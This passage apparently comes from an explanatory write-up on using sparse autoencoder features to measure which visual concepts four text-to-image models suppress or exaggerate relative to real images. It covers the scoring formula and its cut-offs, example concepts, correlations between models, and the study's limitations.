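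δ = σ(average strength in generated images − average strength in real images)

The function σ converts the difference to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no difference. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, which correspond to differences of about −2.2 and 2.2. If a "bird feeder" feature averages 3 in real images and 0.5 in generated ones, δ is σ(−2.5) = 0.08, so it counts as suppressed. But a feature that averages 1 in real images would score 0.27 even if it were absent from generated ones, so the cut-offs can miss weak features.

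Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. All four models tended to suppress concepts more than exaggerate them, and errors tended to be larger for rare concepts than for common ones.

The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions correlated at 0.82, while Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Some gaps therefore depend on the model. Kandinsky, for instance, left out a pan that the other three generated.

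Some generated images had almost the same features as the real ones, apparently because the model had copied a layout from its training data, so a close match does not always mean the model succeeded.

A low δ is weaker evidence than a failed search in a GAN that a model can't draw a concept. A caption may not mention everything in its image, so a model can follow the caption and still leave out a bird feeder. The SAE could also respond differently to generated images, as the segmentation model did when it detected sky in distorted bedrooms. The white documents are stronger evidence because the caption specified solid white and none of the four models produced it. Prompting the models directly for each suppressed concept would show which concepts they can't draw and which they leave out only when the caption doesn't mention them.
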